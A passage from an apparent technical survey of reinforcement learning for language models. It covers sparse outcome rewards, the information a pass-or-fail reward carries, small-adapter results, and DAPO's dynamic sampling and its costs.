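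One of their examples asks for the limit of (e^x − cos x − x) / x² as x approaches 0, which is 1. A successful attempt used L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces the top and bottom of the fraction with their derivatives. Another attempt expanded e^x and cos x as power series and substituted them correctly, but made an error collecting terms and answered 3/2. With an outcome reward, the update favours L'Hôpital's rule and makes the series method less likely, even though both methods are sound. If this happens often enough, it could contribute to the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues observed after training.

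Liu and colleagues estimated how much correct work is penalised by outcome rewards, using 3,000 incorrect rollouts from the training of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They located the first error in each rollout with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In 88 per cent of the rollouts, at least one step came before the first error, and on average 34 per cent of the steps did. These figures are rough because the process reward model and OpenAI's o1 placed the first error at the same step in only 60 per cent of about 300 rollouts checked, although the process reward model usually placed it earlier when they disagreed.

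The researchers also tested whether these correct openings were useful. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed all 32 of its original attempts but found the answer at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. This suggests that the openings helped, but the model also had more chances to succeed, because it made 32 continuations from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem. Even without a useful opening, a model that solves a problem 0.3 per cent of the time would usually fail 32 times in a row but would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 95 per cent of the time.

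### A task with one correct path

Liu and colleagues also proved how large the difference between sparse and denser rewards can become. Their task is a tree with H steps and two actions at each step. Only one path leads to the correct answer, and the policy starts by choosing at random. The task resembles Liao's simulated tasks, but the theorem covers the number of attempts needed to learn the path reliably as well as to find it once.

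With an outcome reward, nothing changes until the policy completes the whole path, which has a probability of 1/2^H at the start. After N successes, the policy chooses the right action at each step on the path with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−ηN)), where η is the learning rate. The average wait for the next success is therefore

(1 + e^(−ηN))^H attempts

Adding up these waits gives a total of at least about 2^H / H attempts for a given learning rate, ignoring constant factors.

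The alternative reward also gives a failed attempt partial credit for every action before its first error. Half of all attempts get the first action right, so the policy starts learning that action immediately. Once it chooses the first action reliably, about half of its attempts also get the second one right, and the same process repeats for each later action. The number of attempts needed then grows only in proportion to H, apart from a logarithmic factor.

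With 20 steps, a learning rate of 0.1 and the outcome reward, the first success takes about 1.05 million attempts on average, and the second takes about another 400,000. The tenth comes fewer than 1,000 attempts after the ninth. Reaching a 90 per cent success rate takes about 1.7 million attempts, and around 60 per cent of them come before the first success. If the good part of a failed attempt earns half the full reward, the policy reaches the same success rate in fewer than 5,000 attempts on average.

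The advantage depends on finding the first error every time. In a benchmark of solutions with marked errors, the process reward model that Liu and colleagues used found the exact step 63 per cent of the time. Correct answers are also much rarer in the tree than they usually are at the start of training, because a pre-trained model does not choose at random and most problems have more than one route to the answer.

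The denser reward produced only a modest gain with real models. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 33.7 per cent after training with GRPO and 35.4 per cent with the denser reward. The training problems came from a collection called MATH, and the model could already solve 59 per cent of a test set drawn from it before training, so successes were not scarce. The theorem is about tasks where almost every attempt fails, so this experiment hardly tests it.

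### A 14-billion-parameter model on real software bugs

All of these difficulties could arise in Verma's attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from software projects on GitHub. The model searched and edited each project by issuing commands in an isolated environment. The project's tests then determined whether the fix worked.

The first version of the run used plain GRPO with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise. Within about 30 training steps, the policy's outputs shrank to about four tokens, and its entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads probability over possible tokens, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. Verma blames the combination of a pass-or-fail reward, very few successes and a lack of safeguards against collapse.

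When every response in a group gets the same reward, the advantage is zero. The run also had no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so these groups left the policy unchanged, and the damage presumably came from the few groups whose rewards differed. Even a few noisy updates can harm a policy when no penalty keeps it close to the reference model.

Verma's sixth version stayed stable for 146 steps but did not learn to fix more bugs. Only about 5 per cent of rollouts passed any test. The average reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, and the highest rewards still came from the same tasks. At a success rate of 5 per cent, a pass-or-fail reward would give all eight rollouts in a group the same score in at least 66 per cent of groups. The figure would probably be higher, because passing some test is easier than fixing the bug.

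But the sixth version did not use a pass-or-fail reward, because Verma had been adding points since the fourth version for things such as running commands, producing output and changing code. These points eliminated the groups in which every rollout scored zero. This gave the policy differences in reward to learn from, but many of them reflected activity rather than progress towards a repair, and the model still did not learn the task.

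Verma also suspects that the model was too small for bugs that span a whole project, that 280 tasks offered too little variety, and that a single final score could not show which of about ten turns mattered. The run cannot separate these explanations. The sixth version changed the learning rate and its schedule, the safeguards against collapse and the limit on turns all at once, although Verma describes the series as changing one thing per version. A comparison with the same model on shorter repairs, scored only by tests, would give a better idea of how much the rarity of success contributed to the failure.

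## How much information a pass-or-fail reward carries

An outcome reward reduces a whole rollout to a pass or a fail, whether the rollout is a hundred tokens long or a million. Information theory measures how much a learner can find out from such a result. Learning that an event of probability q happened provides log2(1/q) bits. For example, the result of a fair coin toss provides 1 bit, and the identity of a card drawn from a shuffled pack of 52 provides 5.7 bits.

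In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord used this measure and concluded that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of training than pre-training does.

### Ord's calculation

Pre-training gives the model the correct next token at every position. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so identifying one token takes about 16 bits for an untrained model, and about 11 bits once its predictions reflect how common each token is. Late in pre-training, the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 bits.

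He checked this against GPT-4, which he estimated had about 10^12 parameters, or 3 × 10^13 bits of storage, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. That is 3 bits of storage per token. The match is weak support, because the calculation counts about 30 bits for every parameter and a network may not use them all. But the argument doesn't need an exact figure, since the gap would still be enormous at 1 bit per token.

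A verifier that only passes or fails a rollout provides at most 1 bit of information, because there are two possible results. To convert this into bits per token, Ord needed the length of a rollout, which the leading companies rarely publish. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and the May 2025 version used about 23,000, so he took 10,000 as a rough minimum for long reasoning. For agents, he started from METR's tests, which allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task. He guessed that the tasks o3 completed half the time took about a million tokens of output.

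A pass-or-fail reward therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token for long reasoning and 0.000001 for long agent tasks. Pre-training's 3 bits per token is 30,000 and 3 million times as much, so Ord's range is if anything slightly low for rollouts of this length. A training step with DeepSeek-R1's 512 rollouts, at 10,000 tokens each, generates about 5 million tokens and provides at most 512 bits. Pre-training on the same number of tokens would provide about 15 million bits.

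The comparison also assumes that a token takes the same computing time in both kinds of training, which makes reinforcement learning look more efficient than it is. A model can process all the tokens of a pre-training document at once, but it has to generate a rollout one token at a time.

### Success rates near zero or one

As Ord notes, a reward provides a full bit only when the policy succeeds half the time. At other success rates the result is less of a surprise. The average information per rollout is the entropy of the reward,

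H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p))

When the probability of success p is 0.01, a success provides 6.6 bits and a failure provides about 0.015 bits. Only one in 100 rollouts succeeds on average, so the average is 0.08 bits per rollout.

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 512 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 240 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 41 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 6 |

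Low success rates and long rollouts both reduce the information a policy receives per token, and their effects multiply. A policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts at a million-token task receives about 1 bit for every 88 million tokens it generates. The formula is symmetrical between success and failure, so a policy that succeeds 99 per cent of the time also receives little information, only 0.08 bits per rollout. Ord points out that this could hinder developers who want to make a model extremely reliable at tasks it can already do.

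The range of informative success rates looks especially narrow on a logarithmic scale. A policy that starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success must improve tenfold three times to reach 1 per cent, and throughout that climb the reward provides less than a tenth of a bit per rollout. If each tenfold rise takes the same amount of training, most of the training happens while the reward is almost uninformative.

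This conclusion depends on the success rate rising tenfold at regular intervals, which the scaling laws of pre-training don't imply. They describe how prediction error falls as compute grows. If the failure rate fell tenfold at regular intervals instead, the policy would take as long to go from 90 to 99 per cent success as from zero to 90. The reward would then be informative for much of early training and become less so only as the policy approached perfection. Even then, a policy that starts near zero on a hard task would have to get through the range where the reward carries little information.

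The entropy formula already accounts for how rare successes are, because it averages over both failures and successes. Treating the noisy updates that come with rare successes as a further loss of information would count that rarity twice.

A group of rollouts on one prompt also provides less than one bit per rollout. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) proves this for a simple model in which every rollout ends in a single answer and only one answer is correct. If a group contains M different answers, the verifier can return at most M + 1 patterns of rewards, one for each answer that might be correct and one in which all of them are wrong. The group therefore provides at most log2(M + 1) bits. Sixteen rollouts provide at most 4.1 bits if all their answers are different, and at most 2 bits if they contain only three different answers.

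Only the pass-or-fail reward in an update depends on which answer is correct. Everything else in the update comes from the policy's own parameters and the text it generated. An update can therefore change billions of parameters and still add at most one bit of information about the correct answer.

This reasoning assumes that the rollout contains no outside information about the answer. The assumption holds for a model solving a mathematics problem unaided, but not for an agent that reads files or search results. If an agent looks up a fact, states it and succeeds, the update makes the tokens stating that fact more likely, and the policy may learn more than 1 bit. Ord's ceiling is therefore less reliable for long agent tasks, which produce his most extreme figure.

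### Why a few bits can be enough

Ord presents his figures as upper limits. A model may not learn everything its training data offer, and some of what it learns is of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He also acknowledges that rewards with intermediate levels could provide more than 1 bit. But he argues that a model would have to learn less than 1 bit per million tokens in pre-training to fall below the limit for million-token rollouts, which is very unlikely given what pre-trained models can do.

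Reinforcement learning works well, which is a problem for the argument. It can produce large gains in a few hundred steps, even though 300 steps at DeepSeek-R1's batch size provide at most about 154,000 bits of information, or less than 20 kilobytes.

One explanation is that these bits concern exactly what the developers want to improve, because the reward depends only on success. Pre-training on a page of algebra provides many bits about the author's phrasing and notation, and only some about how to solve the problem.

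How much information a model needs from the reward depends on what it already knows. Suppose a pre-trained model has 1,000 ways of approaching a type of problem, and one of them works much better than the rest. Picking it out takes only log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. Learning a new language takes far more, because the model has to acquire thousands of words and rules. On this account, reinforcement learning needs a strong pre-trained model because it can supply only the last small part of what the model has to know. That fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

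This defense of reinforcement learning gains less than it seems to from a comparison with training a policy to imitate its own successful rollouts. Defenders sometimes add that reinforcement learning does better even though imitation provides a target for every token. But the policy wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is that the verifier passed them. As *sft v rl* points out, selecting successful rollouts for imitation doesn't escape the limit on information per rollout.

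Ord has another explanation for how reinforcement learning succeeds despite the low ceiling. He suggests that it makes models much better at the tasks developers choose but improves them little on other tasks. DeepMind's agents for Atari video games reached superhuman scores, but training on one game usually made an agent worse at learning another. Pre-training, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody selected. Ord therefore expects fewer unplanned new abilities as developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't easily test this hypothesis because companies rarely publish enough to separate the effects of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

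### Learning with very small adapters

If reinforcement learning passes little information to a model, a small change to the model should be enough to store that information. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines tested this prediction in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original parameters and trains a much smaller set of new ones, called an adapter.

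Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each. At 1 bit per rollout, the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard adapter for the model has 3 million parameters, so it should have had more than enough capacity, and it matched the results of training all 8 billion parameters. In supervised training on larger collections of text, small adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. By the same count, DeepSeek-AI's run without an imitation stage provided at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte, and Thinking Machines predicted that an adapter could reproduce it.

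Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with an adapter that adjusts a model along fixed directions derived from its own weights and shares the same few trainable numbers across many layers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, with four rollouts per problem and three passes through about 7,500 problems. The model scored 91 per cent with 13 parameters and 95 per cent with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83 and 84 per cent with adapters of the same sizes.

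Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each can store 208 bits. The roughly 90,000 rollouts could have provided up to one bit each, or about 90,000 bits in total. So the model reached 91 per cent while retaining only a tiny fraction of the information the rewards could have provided.

The size of the improvement is less clear. Morris and colleagues give a starting score of 76 per cent, which would make the gain 15 points. But their results table lists 88.2 per cent for this model before training and 76.0 per cent for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. If 88.2 is the right baseline, the gain is only about three points, and the small supervised adapters made the model worse.

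The harder benchmarks are better evidence. In runs trained on harder problems, the average score across six mathematics benchmarks was 40.3 per cent before training, 50.1 after training 13 parameters and 55.2 after training all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement from training all of them. However, the figures for the untrained and fully trained models come from another research group, so differences in testing could have affected the comparison.

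Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and mainly learned a different style, perhaps including longer answers. They attribute the weakness of supervised training to the fact that a worked solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so training pushes the model to store all of them. When a policy samples many rollouts, the features that lead to success recur with high rewards, while the irrelevant ones cancel out.

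The supervised runs also used solutions that the model had not written, which may account for part of the difference. All the tests were in mathematics. Training fewer than five parameters barely improved the Llama models. The Qwen models' pre-training data may have included similar problems, in which case they had even less to learn from the training.

Both adapter experiments are consistent with Ord's ceiling, but neither confirms that the ceiling limits learning. A small adapter would also be enough if the reward provided plenty of information and the task required little. In the 13-parameter run, the task evidently required very little.

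### Denser feedback on the same rollouts

A more direct test is to keep the policy's own rollouts, as in reinforcement learning, but increase the feedback on them. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a stronger model grades every token of these rollouts. According to Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, the method reached 70 per cent on the 2024 AIME with 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning.

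That tenfold saving is large, but the number of scores per rollout rose from one to possibly thousands, so counting bits would have greatly overestimated the benefit. The method also needs a teacher that can already do the task, and it can't easily improve a policy beyond that teacher's level.

Theory also suggests that learning speed need not rise in proportion to the amount of feedback. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, analysed a learner that models a random process producing one binary token at a time. The learner sees either the whole sequence or only its last token. If d measures the complexity of the process and the sequence has d² tokens, seeing only the last token multiplies the number of examples needed by about d, ignoring logarithmic factors. When d is 100, for example, the learner sees one token per example instead of 10,000 but needs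 only about 100 times as many examples.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn from the last tokens alone, though one can learn from whole sequences. This result is for supervised learning without rewards, so the numbers don't carry over to GRPO. But it shows that a learner can receive enough information and still be unable to use it in a reasonable time.

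The information argument is strongest when a model has to learn facts it doesn't know. A million arbitrary facts of 20 bits each contain 20 million bits, nearly four times the most that the rewards in DeepSeek-AI's whole run could carry. Without tools or other outside information, no pass-or-fail training of that length could teach them all. Pre-training could in principle teach them in about 7 million tokens. The argument is much less useful for predicting how quickly a policy can improve at something it already does occasionally, because that may take only a few hundred bits.

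### Training compute against inference compute

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord made a separate, empirical comparison of two ways to improve a reasoning model with more compute. A developer can train it for longer with reinforcement learning or let it generate more tokens when answering, which increases inference compute. He estimated that training compute has to grow 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

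The estimate comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a 100-fold increase in training compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The slope for training is roughly half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so matching the 60-point gain from inference would take about 10,000 times as much training compute. This figure is sensitive to how one reads the chart, since a rise of exactly 33 points per 100-fold increase would imply about 4,300 times as much.

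Ord found a similar slope in a later chart, where accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute from o1 to o3. He argued that such growth had been feasible only because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of total training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the compute for the whole training run by 5.5.

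The information argument does not imply the poor scaling, though he regards the two as consistent. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the information received, receiving 10,000 times less information per unit of compute shifts the curve sideways but leaves its slope unchanged. The slope would fall only if the reward became less informative during training, for instance because rollouts got longer.

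Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the estimate because the charts contain few data points, the original version has no numbers on its compute axes, and outsiders can't see the details that might affect the slope. Ord found a version with relative numbers, which partly answers these objections. Epoch AI's more serious objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In one study of reinforcement learning at much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope in OpenAI's chart would eliminate the gap between training and inference.

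OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost, so its early runs may be a poor guide to later ones. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the inference cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task by reasoning for longer, letting it do so is often more efficient than training it further. But models can't solve some tasks however long they reason, and further reinforcement learning has enabled them to solve some of those.

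## Dynamic sampling of training prompts

Dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful groups in a GRPO batch constant, while the number of prompts sampled varies. The training system discards uniform groups, which add nothing to the update, and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong introduced dynamic sampling in *DAPO* (2025) and released their code and training data. DAPO, short for decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization, is a modified version of GRPO.

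### How DAPO fills a batch

One training step has six stages:

1. The system draws a set of prompts from the training data.
2. The current policy generates 16 rollouts for each prompt.
3. A verifier gives each rollout 1 if its answer is correct and −1 if not.
4. The system discards every group that is all correct or all wrong and stores the rest.
5. If it has stored fewer than 512 groups, it returns to the first stage and draws new prompts.
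6. Once it has 512, it computes the advantages within each group and updates the policy.

A full batch therefore has 8,192 rollouts, which DAPO uses in 16 successive updates of 512 rollouts each. Scoring failures −1 instead of 0 does not change the advantages, because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the filter as keeping a group only if the standard deviation of its rewards is above zero. This standard deviation has to be calculated from correctness rewards alone, because many training runs also reward format or penalise length, which can give different total rewards to 16 rollouts that all failed.

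The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pre-trained model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They tested it on the 2024 AIME, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem. Each row of the table adds one change to the version above it.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
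| + a gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, 8 points, and raised the score above the 47 that DeepSeek had reported for reinforcement learning on the same model. But it was added last, so the 8 points measure its effect on a method that already had the other changes. The AIME has only 30 problems, so 8 points is about two and a half problems, and a single score per version doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary.

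The DAPO team were also worried mainly about prompts that had become too easy. In their runs, the policy answered a growing share of prompts correctly every time. On long tasks, most uniform groups contain only failures, and DAPO's results are weaker evidence about those.

### Steps and rollouts

*DAPO* plots its progress against gradient updates, and it uses the same measure to claim that it beat DeepSeek's score in half the training steps. This measure doesn't count discarded rollouts. Xu and Ding (2025) warn in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* that the number of sampling steps behind such results is normally a multiple of the number of learning steps, for instance five times.

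*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that DAPO's released settings generate 1,536 groups per step to train on 512. With three times as many rollouts per step, a run that takes half as many steps still generates 1.5 times as many rollouts in total, assuming that both runs used batches of the same size.

The DAPO team found that the extra sampling had little effect on total training time, partly because the run needed fewer steps. They also point out that the longest answers usually determine how long generation takes, so extra rollouts can run on processors that would otherwise be idle. Using a smaller model, Zhang and colleagues found that DAPO generated three times as many rollouts as GRPO but took only twice as long, at about 500 seconds per step compared with 250.

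Some of the gain per step must come from having more useful data in each update. If 70 per cent of groups are uniform, a batch of 512 contains about 154 useful ones, and its updates are about 1.8 times as noisy as those from 512 useful groups. A developer could get the same improvement without a filter by drawing about 1,700 prompts for every update. The filter adjusts that number automatically as the policy changes, and it avoids the computation of processing useless groups in the update.

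### The price of a usable group

If every prompt has the same success rate p and each group has G rollouts, the formula for uniform groups implies that the system must generate an average of

1 / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

groups to obtain one it can use.

Xu and Ding calculate something different, the cost of resampling a single prompt until it has produced both a success and a failure. If the first rollout succeeds, which has probability p, the wait for a failure is 1/(1 − p) further rollouts on average. If it fails, the wait for a success is 1/p. Weighting the two cases gives

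expected rollouts = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

| Success rate | Groups per usable group, G = 16 | Rollouts per usable group | Rollouts when resampling one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16 | 3 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 20 | 10.1 |
| 1% | 6.7 | 108 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 1,008 | 1,000 |

When successes are rare, both procedures need about 1/p rollouts to get one success. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, filling DAPO's batch of 512 groups would take about 516,000 rollouts, or more than 5 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens per rollout.

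Xu and Ding present their formula as the number of rollouts DAPO needs, but DAPO's published algorithm moves on to new prompts instead of resampling the same one. The difference is large when prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 50 per cent of the time and the other half 0.1 per cent of the time. Resampling each prompt until it yields both a correct and an incorrect answer takes about 500 rollouts per prompt on average, nearly all of them on the hard half. DAPO needs about 32 rollouts per usable group.

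DAPO needs less compute here because it discards nearly all the groups from hard prompts. These prompts make up half the training data but under 2 per cent of the groups that survive the filter. The policy would learn almost nothing from them even without the filter, since groups with uniform rewards contribute nothing to training. But the filter makes this problem easier to miss, because every batch is full and the training curves look healthy.

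Developers usually cap the number of prompts they sample to fill a batch. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to turn questions into database queries, draws 12 candidate prompts for every place in the batch and generates 16 rollouts for each candidate. Places left empty contribute nothing to the update. This much sampling would usually fill the batch if every prompt had a success rate of 1 per cent, but at 0.1 per cent about four places in five would stay empty.

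### Conflicting results on accuracy

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) found no benefit from the filter. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with eight rollouts per prompt on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. Accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. The filter also added more than 25 per cent to the time per step. DAPO without the filter scored 53.3 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 50.8 for GRPO, but Lian's benchmark table omits DAPO with the filter.

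Lian's explanation does not fit DAPO. Lian assumes that the filter can remove the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare, so that the best of these gets a positive advantage. DAPO keeps or discards each group of answers as a whole, so any group that remains in the batch still has all its correct answers.

The difference in scale more likely explains the conflict. Lian's model had about a twentieth as many parameters as the DAPO team's, and the puzzle needs much shorter answers than competition mathematics. The filter's modest overhead also suggests that it had relatively few groups to replace. This evidence doesn't show that the filter was harmless in Lian's run, but one small model on one puzzle isn't enough to overturn the DAPO result.

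The evidence for the filter is stronger in search agents, whose rewards are sparser. *DSPO* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions through repeated searches, with a reward of 1 only if the final answer contained the correct text. The model's average score across seven benchmarks was 0.531 with the filter and 0.313 without it.

That gap probably overstates the filter's own effect. DSPO also clips the probability of a whole answer rather than that of each token. When Gu and colleagues removed that change and kept the filter, the score was 0.406, only slightly above the 0.377 of a GRPO baseline with neither. The filter also made the system generate more rollouts for each update, so the runs did not have equal budgets.

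Zhang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because their GRPO and DAPO runs used the same update rule but sampled differently. On four mathematics benchmarks, the filter raised the average from 42.2 to 42.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 26.5 to 27.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three times as many rollouts. These gains are much smaller than the 8 points in the DAPO table, but the models were also smaller, and the Qwen model could write at most 3,072 tokens per answer, compared with 20,480 in the DAPO run. Together, the results suggest that the filter usually helps per update, though how much depends heavily on the run. They don't settle whether it helps per rollout.

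### Whether the filter overweights mistakes

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, object to dynamic sampling on theoretical grounds. They proved that filtering multiplies the average advantage of correct and wrong answers to a prompt by different factors:

factor for correct answers = 1 / (1 − p^(G−1))

factor for wrong answers = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

A wrong answer has an advantage of zero if the other G − 1 answers in its group are also wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^(G−1). The filter removes those zeros, so the average advantage of the remaining wrong answers grows in magnitude. On a hard prompt, the filter removes many wrong answers but almost no correct ones, because a group is rarely all correct. With p = 0.1 and G = 8, it multiplies the average advantage by about 1.92 for wrong answers and 1.00 for correct ones. With G = 16, the factors are 1.26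 and 1.00.

Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard prompts the filter makes the policy learn to avoid the mistakes it has made instead of building on its rare successes. The theorem is correct, but this conclusion does not follow from it, because the filter also changes the proportions of correct and wrong answers in the batch. With p = 0.1 and G = 8, filtering reduces wrong answers from 90 in 100 to about 82.4 and raises correct answers from 10 to about 17.6. The total push away from wrong answers grows by a factor of (82.4 × 1.92) / 90, or 1.76, and the total push towards correct answers grows by the same factor.

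The advantages in every GRPO group sum to zero, so the positive and negative totals must be equal in size. Filtering only replaces groups that had no effect on training with groups that do. Differences in length between correct and wrong answers can upset the balance, with or without filtering.

Gan and colleagues' proposed remedy may still be useful. It doubles the advantage of correct answers in any group where fewer than half are correct. In their experiments this raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 34.6 to 39.6 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 41.5 to 46.9 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one. They chose the best checkpoint of each run and compared several multipliers on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates the result. One would have to try the doubling on GRPO without the filter to find out whether it corrects a fault in the filter or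 simply helps on hard prompts.

This does not conflict with the DAPO results. Gan and colleagues found that ordinary DAPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points on the smaller model and 3.8 on the larger one, though an unknown part of those gains came from DAPO's other changes.

### Cheaper ways to find useful groups

*Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that dynamic sampling saves the compute needed to train on a useless group but not the compute needed to generate it, which is larger when rollouts are long. Several methods try to reduce the compute used for generation.

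**Stopping early and reusing old successes.** AR3PO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, generates up to two rounds of four answers per prompt. It skips the second round if the first produces a correct answer. If all eight answers are wrong, AR3PO replaces one with a correct answer to the same prompt from an earlier training step, if one is available.

The old answer came from an earlier version of the policy, and training on it directly can make updates unstable. One version of AR3PO therefore uses it only to calculate the advantages. This gives each wrong answer a negative advantage instead of zero, so the policy learns to avoid those answers. The other version also trains on the old answer, after recalculating the probability the current policy gives each of its tokens.

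AR3PO matched DAPO's average scores, at 43.1 per cent for the Qwen model and 27.8 per cent for the Llama model. On the Qwen model, it used 5.7 rollouts per prompt, or about 2,900 per step, while DAPO used 12,288 per step. After the first pass through the data, the share of prompts without a correct answer fell from about 30 per cent to under 20 per cent with AR3PO but stayed near 30 per cent with GRPO.

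AR3PO has two limitations. It stops with a uniform group if the first four answers are all correct, which happens 66 per cent of the time on a prompt with a 90 per cent success rate. It also has nothing to reuse for a prompt that the policy has never solved.

**Predicting difficulty.** A system that could predict which prompts will give mixed results would not have to generate rollouts for the rest. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains an estimator alongside the policy and generates rollouts only for prompts with an intermediate predicted success rate. GRESO skips prompts whose rewards were uniform on earlier passes through the data, which takes almost no extra compute but cannot help on the first pass.

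Two more recent methods are designed for the start of training, when there are no past results to use. *ThinkPrior* (2026) estimates difficulty without generating rollouts, and *Where Groups Split* (2026) predicts which prompts will produce mixed groups. Both can be combined with dynamic sampling, which then discards fewer groups.

*Selective Rollout* stops a group of rollouts partway through if the attempts have hardly diverged after a certain number of steps, because they will probably all end the same way. This suits long agent tasks, where most of the computation happens in later steps. It misses groups in which every attempt fails in a different way, so the method still needs DAPO's filter at the end.

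**Doing without groups.** Xu and Ding generate a single rollout per prompt and calculate its advantage from a running estimate of that prompt's success rate, rather than from other rollouts in a group. In their GRPO run, the share of rollouts wasted in uniform groups rose from about 60 to over 80 per cent. Compared with GRPO, their method raised the accuracy of majority votes among 32 answers from 60.4 to 63.8 per cent, but the average accuracy of single answers only from 55.7 to 56.0 per cent. They did not compare it with DAPO.

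The running estimate also determines which prompts the system draws. If v is a prompt's estimated success rate, its weight is √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05. A prompt at 50 per cent has a weight of 0.55 and one at zero has 0.05, so the system draws the first 11 times as often. The first estimate comes from eight rollouts, and a prompt with a true success rate of 1 per cent has a 92 per cent chance of producing no successes in those eight. Because of the added 0.05, the system still sometimes draws such prompts, and later rollouts can correct the estimate.

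**Curricula.** Weighting prompts this way is a mild curriculum, because the preferred prompts change as the policy improves. A stricter version works in stages. At the start of each stage, the current policy attempts the whole training set, and the developers remove prompts that it always or never solves. This takes a full round of rollouts per stage, and the selection goes out of date as training continues. Developers can also move from easier to harder tasks, but this requires tasks at graded levels of difficulty.

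### Dividing a fixed number of rollouts

Developers with a fixed budget must divide it among the number of prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt and the number of training steps. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) treats this as a scaling problem and examines how best to use sampling compute as it grows. The best division depends on how often the policy succeeds, as an example with a budget of 512 rollouts shows.

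| Division of 512 rollouts | Usable groups at p = 50% | Usable groups at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 64 prompts × 8 | 63.5 | 4.9 |
| 32 prompts × 16 | 32 | 4.8 |
| 8 prompts × 64 | 8 | 3.8 |

When the success rate is 50 per cent, small groups are far better for learning from many prompts. When it is 1 per cent, successes are so rare that group size hardly matters, although a lone success gets more weight in a larger group. Its advantage in a group of G samples is √(G − 1), which is 2.6 for a group of 8 and 7.9 for a group of 64.

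One group size cannot suit every prompt. To have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, a group needs about 22 rollouts at a success rate of 10 per cent, 230 at 1 per cent and 2,300 at 0.1 per cent. It therefore makes sense to move rollouts from easy prompts to hard ones, and AR3PO does this within narrow limits. It used an average of 6.95 rollouts on prompts that the policy had solved less than a fifth of the time and about 4 on those it had solved more than four-fifths of the time. Going much further is worthwhile only if the policy can learn something from hard prompts that it can't learn from easier ones. A usable group from a prompt with a 1 per cent success rate takes about 100 rollouts, enough for a dozen groups of eight from prompts at 50 per cent.

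### Prompts that the policy never solves

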